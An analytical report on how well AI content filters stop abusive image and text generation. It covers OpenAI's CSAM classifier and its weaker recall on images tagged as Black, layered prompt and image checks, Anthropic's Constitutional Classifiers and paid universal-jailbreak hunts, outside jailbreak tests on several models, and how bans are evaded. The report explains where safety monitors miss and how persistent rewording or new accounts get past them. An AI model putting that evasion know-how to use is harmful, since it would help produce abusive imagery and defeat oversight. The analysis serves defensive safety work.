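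OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on labelled images that it had kept out of training, and online, on images that users had uploaded. The offline tests can measure recall because the abusive images are already labelled. In the online test, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct.

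This would let reviewers do the same useful work in about half the time, but "twice as likely" is only a relative measure. If OpenAI's old tool had performed like the imaginary classifier above, the new one would cut the number of flags from 10,899 to about 5,670 and raise precision from 8% to 16%, so about five flags in six would still be false. The comparison also doesn't measure how many images both tools miss. And it used uploads, whereas moderating an uncensored image model is largely about checking its outputs. According to ROOST, the card includes OpenAI's results for AI-generated as well as photographic material. The AI-generated results are more relevant, but tests on collected examples can't show how well the classifier would perform on everything a new generator's users produce.

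OpenAI describes in detail how precision trades off against recall. An organisation can use this to choose a threshold that suits its number of reviewers, but it would still need a trial on its own traffic to know how many flags to expect.

Partners who tried the classifier early reported quite different kinds of result:

- fal, which hosts image and video models, had reviewers check the flags in which the classifier was most confident. They confirmed 72% as new CSAM. This is a measure of precision at the top of the scale, and it doesn't show how much abuse received lower scores.
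- invideo AI, a video-making service, found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier, so the true precision could be higher or lower.
- SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall on one type of material, with no false-alarm rate beside it.

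Averaging these numbers or ranking the partners by them would be a mistake. The fal result is still encouraging, because most of the classifier's confident flags on a real generative service were correct. Reviewers there who started with those flags would see far fewer than eleven false alarms for every real case.

The classifier's known limits, according to the card, include weaker performance on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not yet tested it on video. The largest gap that outside writers have highlighted is between racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black. For the other racial groups in the card, it caught between 84.5% and 90.3%.

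The classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 97 to 155 of every 1,000 from each of the other groups. The miss rate is therefore two and a half to four times as high. An overall average could easily hide this difference. If 5% of the abusive images in a test set were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, total recall would still be 85.7%.

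The cause is unclear from these figures. The training data may have contained too few such images, or the test images may have differed in some other way, such as quality. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what a classifier responds to. A service could lower its threshold to catch more of these images, but it would also get more false alarms. Other detectors may be biased in the opposite direction. Leu and colleagues found more errors on lighter skin in the nudity classifiers they audited, so each classifier needs its own test.

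Rodriguez and colleagues are nevertheless positive about the card overall. They argue that hiding a weakness protects no one, and that safety teams need these numbers to set thresholds and decide when to involve a person. They want OpenAI to investigate the gap and demonstrate improvement. They also point out that no one can tell whether rival classifiers are better, because their developers publish no comparable results. Switching to a competitor merely because it has not disclosed a gap would be a mistake. Camille François, one of the five authors, works at ROOST, so this assessment comes from outside OpenAI but is not fully independent of the launch. The criticism of the racial gap is more persuasive because it comes from people with reason to be friendly.

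### Models that read the rules

Developers train a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a policy. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, and learns whatever distinguishes the permitted examples from the prohibited ones. If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. This is inconvenient for a service with loose rules, which may want to permit a violent sex scene in a novel but block the same scene when it is about a named neighbour.

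A reasoning model can judge content against a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that do this for text. The developer supplies the policy and the message or conversation to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns its verdict and reasoning to the developer. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, so an adult fiction site and a homework app could use the same model with different policies.

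OpenAI trained its internal version, called Safety Reasoner, by giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the models on a set of text that OpenAI released in 2022 and on ToxicChat, which consists of questions that people put to a chatbot. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number and fall sharply if either is poor.

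| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version (20b) | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version (120b) | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 76.7% | 80.4% |

The special training raised the larger open model's score by about two and a half points, and the smaller model did as well as the larger one. An F1 score of 82.9% is respectable but still leaves many errors. For instance, it could mean a precision of 75% with a recall of about 93%. The test sets also contain many more violations than ordinary traffic would. They cover general moderation, so the scores don't measure how well the models detect CSAM in particular.

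OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so collecting those examples may be worthwhile for a serious, well-understood category. It also says that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. That would be a noticeable expense for a small company running an uncensored model on thin margins.

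To save money, OpenAI often runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the content it flags to the reasoning model. In the example with 10 million images, a reasoning model that could judge pictures would examine the 10,899 flagged images, about one in a thousand. It might clear many of the false alarms before a person saw them, but it could not recover the 100 prohibited images that the fast classifier missed. The developer therefore has to set the fast classifier for high recall and accept many flags.

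OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoning check in the background while the user continues, and intervenes if the check finds a problem. That may be fine for a long conversation that gradually becomes harmful, but it is much less useful for a fake nude, which the user may have saved before the check finishes. For image generation and its video model Sora 2, OpenAI instead uses Safety Reasoner to check outputs step by step and block unsafe ones in real time.

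### Facts that are missing from the picture

Better reasoning helps a model apply a complicated rule to the evidence it has, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence, and an image contains no evidence of consent. Someone may agree to pose for a picture but not to its publication, or agree to both and later withdraw consent, and the file is the same in each case.

A detector that receives only the image cannot distinguish pictures made or shared without consent from consensual ones that look the same, however much training data it has. Suppose a service receives 1,000 realistic nude pictures of real adults, 300 of them made or shared without consent, with no visible difference between the groups. Blocking all 1,000 gives perfect recall and 30% precision. Blocking half of them catches about 150 of the 300, with about the same precision.

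To do better, the service needs information from elsewhere. Some can come from the wording of the prompt, as in the earlier example of the colleague's photograph. A service can also ask for proof that the person agreed, or refuse to make sexual images of real people altogether. If it refuses them all, it only has to judge whether the person is real, which is somewhat easier than judging consent, since consent can't be determined from the image alone. People can also report images of themselves. Children in the UK, for example, can use Report Remove to report sexual images of themselves for removal or blocking, and hash matching can then find copies. But this works only once an image exists and the person in it has found out.

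Age causes a different problem because a fictional person has no date of birth, so researchers can't check an age estimator's guess against the truth as they can for a real person. The prompt may specify a woman of 25 while the picture looks like a girl of 14. Her age can be judged only from her appearance and clues such as a school uniform, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases.

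Safer by Thorn's definition of CSAM includes computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from an actual minor, so a developer has to train its classifier on human opinions about apparent age. If two careful reviewers disagree on one in five borderline pictures, no classifier can agree with both of them on more than four in five. Drawings are even harder to classify because many styles give adults large eyes and small bodies. SafetyKit's 90% figure shows that a classifier can recognise many drawings that sexualise children, but without a false-alarm rate we can't tell how many drawings of adults the classifier would also flag.

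A service can partly avoid the problem by refusing sexual images of anyone who looks younger than, say, 25 rather than 18. This will block some lawful pictures of young adults. For CSAM that is probably acceptable, especially with fictional people, since the user can ask for someone who looks older.

### What the law lets developers test

Most of the uncertainty about these detectors would shrink if independent researchers could test them all on the same images. The law makes this hard, for good reason. Testing a detector on CSAM requires existing illegal images, and testing whether a generator can make CSAM may create new ones. Researchers have no general right to possess or create such images, even for safety work.

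The practical solution for detector developers is to work with an organisation that is allowed to hold the material, as OpenAI did with NCMEC, but the developer then depends on what that partner's collection contains. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that classifiers developed with the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database would perform differently from OpenAI's. A collection built from past cases may also contain few images in the style of a model released last month.

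OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests in its model card, and ROOST has started research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. A shared test could run each company's detector where the images are already held. Part of the obstacle is that testing is difficult and legally risky, so every company waits for another to publish, which ROOST calls a "tragedy of first movers". The first company to reveal a gap like the one between 61% and 90% risks criticism that its competitors avoid by not publishing.

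Generators pose the harder legal problem. American law forbids testing a model with even simulated CSAM, so a developer can test whether its model produces adult nudity and whether it draws realistic children, but not whether a determined user can combine the two. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, reports that OpenAI has proposed a legal safe harbour for companies that detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence or do safety research in good faith. The safe harbour would exclude negligent or unlawful conduct. It might let companies try to generate illegal images, depending on how legislators defined safety research.

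In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM. The plan also covered non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. Authorised testers could measure failure rates directly instead of guessing them from related material.

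Direct testing would still take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one abusive request in 1,000 succeeds, a tester needs to make about 3,000 representative attempts and have none succeed. If one did, the tester would have created an illegal image, and someone would have to examine it, record how it came about and store or destroy it lawfully.

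## How much do several layers stop together?

A service can make up for a weak detector by adding another, provided that the two don't miss the same images. Suppose one check misses 10% of prohibited images and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss 20% of 10%, or 2%. If the second check also misses every image the first one misses, the pair will miss 10%, the same as the first check alone. To find out how much the mistakes overlap, a company has to run both checks on the same images and count those that both miss. OpenAI did this in April 2026 for ChatGPT Images 2.0, using prompts designed to produce prohibited images. Its two checks together caught 96.1% of the prohibited images in one mode and 87.5% in another. In both modes, the user would have seen a prohibited image in fewer than 1% of attempts.

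### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to make the system break its rules on sex, violence and other subjects. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which ones broke the rules. It then worked out which of those pictures each check would have stopped. The prompt check runs before the request reaches the generator, and the image check monitors the generator's inputs and finished pictures.

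OpenAI tested two modes. It trained thinking mode, in which the system reasons before it draws, to make harmful requests safe. Standard mode does much less of this. Thinking mode's total is larger because it produced so few forbidden pictures on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough of them.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
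| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the image check alone would have let through 87 forbidden pictures. The prompt check would have stopped 60 of them, so adding it cut the failures by more than two thirds.

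The last row is surprising because thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as standard mode, yet its users would have seen them at almost the same rate. The difference between 0.87% and 0.84% isn't meaningful, because with only 27 and 58 failures, chance alone could change either rate by a quarter or more.

### Whether the checks miss the same pictures

If the two checks failed independently, the share of forbidden pictures that both missed would be the product of their miss rates. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% and the prompt check missed 22.8%, so independent checks would both miss 2.9%, or about 20 pictures. In fact, both checks missed 27, or 3.9%. In thinking mode, the miss rates were 23.1% and 52.2%, so independent checks would both miss 12.0%, or about 56 pictures. Both checks missed 58, or 12.5%.

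So the two checks' results were only weakly related. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check also caught and 69% of those it missed, so a picture that got past one check was slightly more likely to get past the other. This difference could be chance, since independent checks would show a gap this large about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, the two figures were almost the same, at 48% and 46%.

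This is about as good as a designer could expect from two checks that one company built to enforce the same rules. A likely reason is that they use different evidence. The prompt check doesn't examine the finished picture, so it will miss a harmless-sounding request that produces a forbidden picture, but the image check may still catch that picture easily.

Thinking mode and the checks overlap much more in what they stop. If thinking mode had prevented forbidden pictures at random, the checks would have caught 96.1% of the remaining ones, as they did in standard mode, and missed about 18 of the 6,944 pictures. They actually missed 58. The prompt check's recall fell the most, from 77% to 48%. The model and the checks probably handle the same requests well. Thinking mode turns a blatant request into something harmless, and the forbidden pictures it still draws come mostly from requests whose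 wording reveals little.

These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to put filters around an uncensored model. Out of every 3,112 attempts, thinking mode would produce about 208 forbidden pictures and standard mode 685, but users would see 26 and 27 of them, respectively. The checks stopped almost all of the extra 477. If the pattern held, a model with no restraint would mainly add blatant pictures that filters are good at catching. More pessimistically, if every prompt produced a forbidden picture and the checks still caught only 96.1% of them, users would see about 123 instead of 27. OpenAI's results aren't enough to tell which is right, because even standard mode is far from uncensored. It drew something acceptable for 78% of the prompts that OpenAI had designed to get something forbidden.

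Two features of the test probably make the checks look better than they are. First, the 685 forbidden pictures include only those that the automated grader recognised. If the grader and the image check both miss the same pictures, those pictures count as safe. Thirty such pictures that the prompt check also missed would more than double the failures in standard mode and lower the combined recall to 92%.

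The other is that OpenAI wrote the prompts in advance. The results show how often a given prompt gets through, but a user who keeps rewording a blocked request is in effect searching for gaps that the checks share, and independent errors protect less against such a user.

### Results by subject for Images 2.5

The April results don't separate sexual pictures from violent or political ones, but the system card OpenAI published for Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 does. The table shows the results for one of the two versions of Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, with Images 2.0 in the last column for comparison.

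| Subject of the prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
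| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Everything else | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. On every other subject, at least 73% of prompts led to a safe picture, so the filters had relatively little to block. OpenAI relies on its filters most for sexual content, which is also the subject that matters most to anyone releasing an uncensored image model.

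The 0.52% failure rate is uncertain because it reflects only one unsafe picture, judging by the percentages in that row, which fit a set of about 193 prompts. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. The other version, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, showed two unsafe pictures in this category, and Images 2.0 showed four. OpenAI notes that the differences in unsafe pictures shown are not statistically significant on any subject, so the apparent improvement since Images 2.0 may be luck.

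"Blocked" covers every prompt that OpenAI's moderation stopped, including those it stopped before the generator drew anything, and nobody knows which of those would have led to a forbidden picture. To test the filters properly, OpenAI would have to run every prompt through the model and score the checks afterwards, as it did in April, and preferably use a model that refuses nothing.

Even a perfect block rate on these sexual prompts would be poor evidence that a filter could work for a service that allows adult nudity. ChatGPT restricts erotic requests in general, so its filters can block nearly anything sexual without breaking the company's own rules. A service that allows adult nudity has to make a much finer distinction, letting most sexual pictures through while stopping those that show children or real people who never consented.

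The rates in the last column can be compared only between systems that went through the same test. In standard mode, 0.87% of attempts got past both checks of Images 2.0 in April, but 1.64% did in September. Different prompts, grading or settings could each explain the change. So although the September rate for Images 2.5, 1.09%, is higher than the April rate for Images 2.0, this doesn't show that Images 2.5 is worse. In the September test, it did slightly better than Images 2.0.

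OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If one in 10,000 came from a prompt as hostile as those in the test, there would be 400,000 such prompts a week, and a failure rate of 1.09% would produce about 4,400 unsafe images. The September rate describes an older version, since OpenAI introduced Images 2.6 on 4 November and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

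### Anthropic's filters for dangerous text

Anthropic has published a measure of how much its text filters hinder ordinary users, which OpenAI's two image cards lack. The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trained classifiers on them. In the original system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it.

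Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the main result for that system. Without the classifiers, 86% of attempts to bypass Claude's safety training succeeded. With them, 4.4% did, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This comes closer than the image tests to showing what filters can do for an uncensored model, because Claude's own refusals stopped only about one attack in seven.

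*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's website, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A large company might accept this to block weapons content, but a small service that wanted similar protection for several kinds of content would struggle to pay for it.

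*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. This made the system harder to beat but increased its compute use by 50%. Anthropic then added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute. It examined everything and passed only about 10% of the traffic to the exchange classifier.

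Finally, Anthropic replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange is. During training, Anthropic averaged the score over 16 consecutive fragments of text so that one odd word would not set off the probe. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per fragment of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

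In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

Anthropic tested each design by paying outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight weapons questions in a set. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. A strategy that worked on more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

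| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

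The evidence for a large fall in cost is convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, so expense is now a weak argument against this type of filtering.

The gain in security is less certain than it looks from the table. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. Testers found one in the final system, but even if the rate hadn't changed, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the testers' rewards and questions between rounds. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which is good evidence that beating it takes serious effort. But testers in the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak for the design in the third row, and experts outside the programme found one.

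Anthropic's claim about refusals needs a similar correction. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% under the 2025 system to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and reset its threshold, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. By that comparison the drop is about a third, and most of the improvement came from better tuning and training. The final rate is very low, at one request in 2,000. Anthropic measured it over a month in which the system recorded what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of over-blocking may be even lower.

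### Why the combination matters

Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their layers make the same mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, which cost more to run. This is consistent with OpenAI's prompt and image checks, which were nearly independent. In both cases the layers used different evidence, which makes a second layer more useful than another program trained to read the same text.

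A company that hosts an uncensored open-weight model can read its activations, so it could build a probe too. But the published results are for Claude models that Anthropic trained to refuse dangerous requests. They don't show whether a probe would work as well on a model that never learned to refuse, or on one that was modified to stop refusing.

The errors a service makes depend on how it combines its layers. OpenAI's image system blocks a request if any check flags it, which raises recall but also adds false alarms. If two checks each wrongly stop 1% of allowed requests and their errors are unrelated, together they wrongly stop almost 2%. In Anthropic's two-stage system, and in OpenAI's pairing of a fast classifier with a reasoning model, the second stage can clear many of the first stage's false alarms but can't catch what the first stage missed. Neither of OpenAI's two image cards reports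 how many lawful requests its checks stopped, so the number of false alarms behind the 96.1% recall is unknown.

Filters that work well against weapons questions may also work less well against sexual images. In Anthropic's tests, tricks for getting past the classifiers often made the model's answers worse. One trick reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so worse answers are a further protection, and it makes sense to judge the filters by whether one strategy gets past them on all eight questions. But someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one picture, which doesn't have to be very good.

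### Tests by outsiders

All the results so far come from the companies that built the filters, though Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its own. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five text models and two image generators from several companies. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, tried 30 published attack methods on each of 100 harmful requests. They saw only the responses, so they couldn't tell whether a model's training or an outside filter had failed.

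| Model | Safe responses, standard tests | Safe responses, under attack | Requests on which all 30 attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 0% |

The same report could be used to advertise GPT-5.2, the best of the five, as 92% safe or to criticise it as 6% safe. The last column is very strict because one success among 30 attacks counts as a failure. Even if each attack had only a 4.4% chance of success, the rate that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers, and the attacks succeeded independently, all 30 would fail on only about 26% of requests. A success rate of about 9% per attack would be enough to lower the score to 6%. Unlike a company's average, which describes a single attempt, the column describes what a persistent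 person with a collection of methods can achieve.

The figures in the middle column may be unreliable. An automated judge classed 80.8% of GPT-5.2's responses under attack as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it classed at least a quarter of all responses as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model sometimes refuses and then gives harmful content anyway. This does happen, but a quarter is a large share, and some of it may be the judge's error. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Whatever the correct figures are, determined users still get past the filters on deployed systems, and Anthropic itself says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

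The two image generators were Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On standard tests, Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result 60% of the time and Seedream 48%. Under attack, the rates were 54% and about 20%. These rates are far below the 99% of attempts that OpenAI counts as safe, but the tests used different prompts and different definitions of "safe". OpenAI judges pictures by its own policy, while Ma and colleagues used general categories of harm, so a gory picture that a company deliberately allows can count as a failure. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, the project's website, notes that both generators did badly on violent and disturbing content in one of the standard tests, which is where one would expect such disagreements. Different rules are a less convincing explanation for Seedream's drop from 48% to about 20% under attack.

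The seven models didn't include OpenAI's image generators or Claude, so the report can't be used to check either company's figures. It does suggest why Nano Banana Pro and Seedream differ so much. Nano Banana Pro often turns an unsafe prompt into a milder picture, much as ChatGPT's thinking mode does. XSafeAI calls Seedream's approach "block-or-leak" because it either refuses a prompt outright or, if the prompt gets past its filters, tends to draw something highly toxic. An uncensored model behind filters would be block-or-leak by design, because it wouldn't soften requests that the filters missed.

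## Do bans and warnings stop abusive users?

Someone who can keep rewording a blocked request will probably find a version that the filters miss. A ban limits the number of tries. If filters catch 96.1% of prohibited pictures, as OpenAI's did in one test, and the provider closes the account the first time this happens, a user has only about a 4% chance of getting a prohibited picture. But that assumes the user can't open another account, and some banned users do open new ones. Warnings seem to turn some people away before a ban is needed, though most of the evidence comes from search engines and pornography sites, not image generators.

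### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement normally starts when a classifier, a hash match or another user flags something. Staff may then review it, and the provider can do nothing, warn the user, suspend the account for a fixed time or close it permanently. If the material is apparent CSAM, American law also requires the provider to report it to NCMEC, which passes reports on to the police. The law doesn't require the provider to search for it.

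In September 2025, OpenAI had a strict policy of immediately banning and reporting anyone who uploaded or requested CSAM. If the abuse seemed to be continuing, staff investigated further and sent NCMEC a second report for priority handling. When the abuser was using another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI told the developer and gave it a chance to ban the user. A developer that let a pattern of abuse continue could lose its own access. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no supplier that can apply this pressure.

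OpenAI added a more gradual scheme on 16 November 2026. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), when someone asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children, they now see a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist support. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping the support available. After repeated violations, OpenAI can restrict access for longer, and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities. Neither outlet says how many violations lead to closure or how the scheme fits with the older rule of immediate bans. OpenAI may still apply that rule to people who upload real abuse images.

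OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, such as the usernames or email addresses of suspected offenders. This can alert one company to someone another has already banned. Signals are only leads, though, and they may not identify someone who uses a different email address for each service.

### How much a ban should help

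A simple model shows why bans matter. Suppose the filters catch a share r of a user's prohibited outputs, and the provider closes the account after k catches. The user gets no prohibited output only if the filters catch each of the first k, which has probability r^k, so the chance that at least one gets through before the account closes is 1 − r^k.

With r = 96.1%, a user's chance of receiving at least one prohibited picture before being banned is about 4% for k = 1, 11% for k = 3 and 33% for k = 10. If the provider never closed accounts, a user whose prompts generated 100 prohibited pictures would have a 98% chance of receiving at least one of them, and would receive about four on average. So even a fairly lenient ban would help a lot.

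In the model, every attempt has the same chance of being caught, whatever happened before, but real users learn from blocked requests. If practice lowered r to 87.5%, the figure for k = 3 would triple to 33%.

A more serious problem is that bans depend on flags, and a missed request doesn't produce one. Someone who finds wording that the filters always miss can keep using it without being caught, although in the model he would soon be caught by chance. Bans are therefore weakest against people who have already evaded the filters, unless the provider keeps logs and searches them later.

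The model's assumption that every abuser continues until the account is closed is too pessimistic. The studies of warnings below suggest that many stop sooner.

These figures leave out innocent users, so they make k = 1 look better than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed pictures, and someone makes 1,000 lawful pictures in a year. If the errors are independent, that person has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, an 8% chance of at least three, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of ten or more. In practice, false flags cluster on certain users, such as a medical illustrator whose ordinary work may look suspicious every day. So a ban after one or two catches still needs human review first.

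### Coming back with another account

If a banned user opens new accounts, the permitted catches add up. With m accounts in total, the chance that something gets through rises to 1 − r^(km). Again with r = 96.1%:

| Account closes after | 1 account | 5 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 catch | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 3 catches | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 10 catches | 33% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Someone with 20 accounts that each close at the first catch is more likely to succeed than someone with one account that closes at the tenth. A provider could therefore gain more by making it harder for banned users to return than by banning them sooner. If it bans users at the first catch and half of them return after each ban, a determined user has a 7.5% chance of eventually succeeding. That chance rises to 29% if nine in ten return each time, and to 80% if 99 in 100 do.

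OpenAI has an investigations team that looks for banned users who return, but the company's 2025 statement doesn't include how many it finds. A provider can make it harder to open a new account by asking for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. On an anonymous service with free accounts, a banned user may be able to return within a minute.

Research on other platforms suggests that companies can recognise some returning banned users by their behaviour. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and the same user's later one. The new accounts often had similar usernames and edited similar pages. Their program for matching new accounts to old ones scored a true pair above a false one 97% of the time. An image service may have less evidence to work with, because Wikipedia editors leave a long public record of their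 interests, while someone returning to an image service may get the image they want within three requests. The study also couldn't include people who returned unnoticed, who are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

Reddit closed several hateful communities in 2015. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that more members of these communities than expected left the site, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. This is good evidence that closing a community can change what people do on a platform, but weak evidence about bans on an image generator. Closing a community takes away the audience that people who post insults want, but someone who makes a fake nude in private doesn't need an audience.

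Some abusers use another person's account instead of opening a new one. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The company alleged that a group it calls Storm-2139 had collected customers' login details exposed online, used them to enter hosted AI services and sold the access to others. Buyers used it to make sexual images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

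Each stolen login came with a clean history and a real customer's name. Closing the account would have cut off the customer, while the abuser could buy access to another. An identity check at sign-up would not have helped either, because the real customer would have passed it. It does help to require something at each login that a thief can't copy, such as the hardware keys that OpenAI now requires for individual members of its cybersecurity programme. The lawsuit reached the sellers, which account bans alone might never have done, but a company can't sue everyone who misuses its model.

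### What warnings do

Under OpenAI's new scheme, abusers get a warning before a ban, which gives them more chances. The scheme can still work better than an immediate ban for some users, if the warning persuades them to stop.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that compare people who saw a warning with people who didn't. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a fitness website that the researchers set up for young Australian men. It carried an advertisement for a fictitious site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Visitors who clicked on the advertisement were randomly sent either straight to the fictitious site's entrance or to a warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18.

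Of the 528 people who clicked, 60% of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning and 38% of those who also saw a cartoon of a man being arrested. In the team's earlier experiment, which used pornography advertised as "barely legal" as a lawful substitute for CSAM, a warning about the law or police monitoring cut the share who tried to enter from 73% to 50%. So the warnings stopped roughly three in ten of the people who would otherwise have tried to enter.

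A warning can offer help instead of making a threat. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* describes a similar experiment with 474 men that included offers of help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as finding that offers of help and threats deterred people about equally well.

These experiments measured one decision on one site, so the researchers couldn't see whether the men who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere. Most participants were probably curious visitors who had come for fitness advice, not people who had set out to find abuse images.

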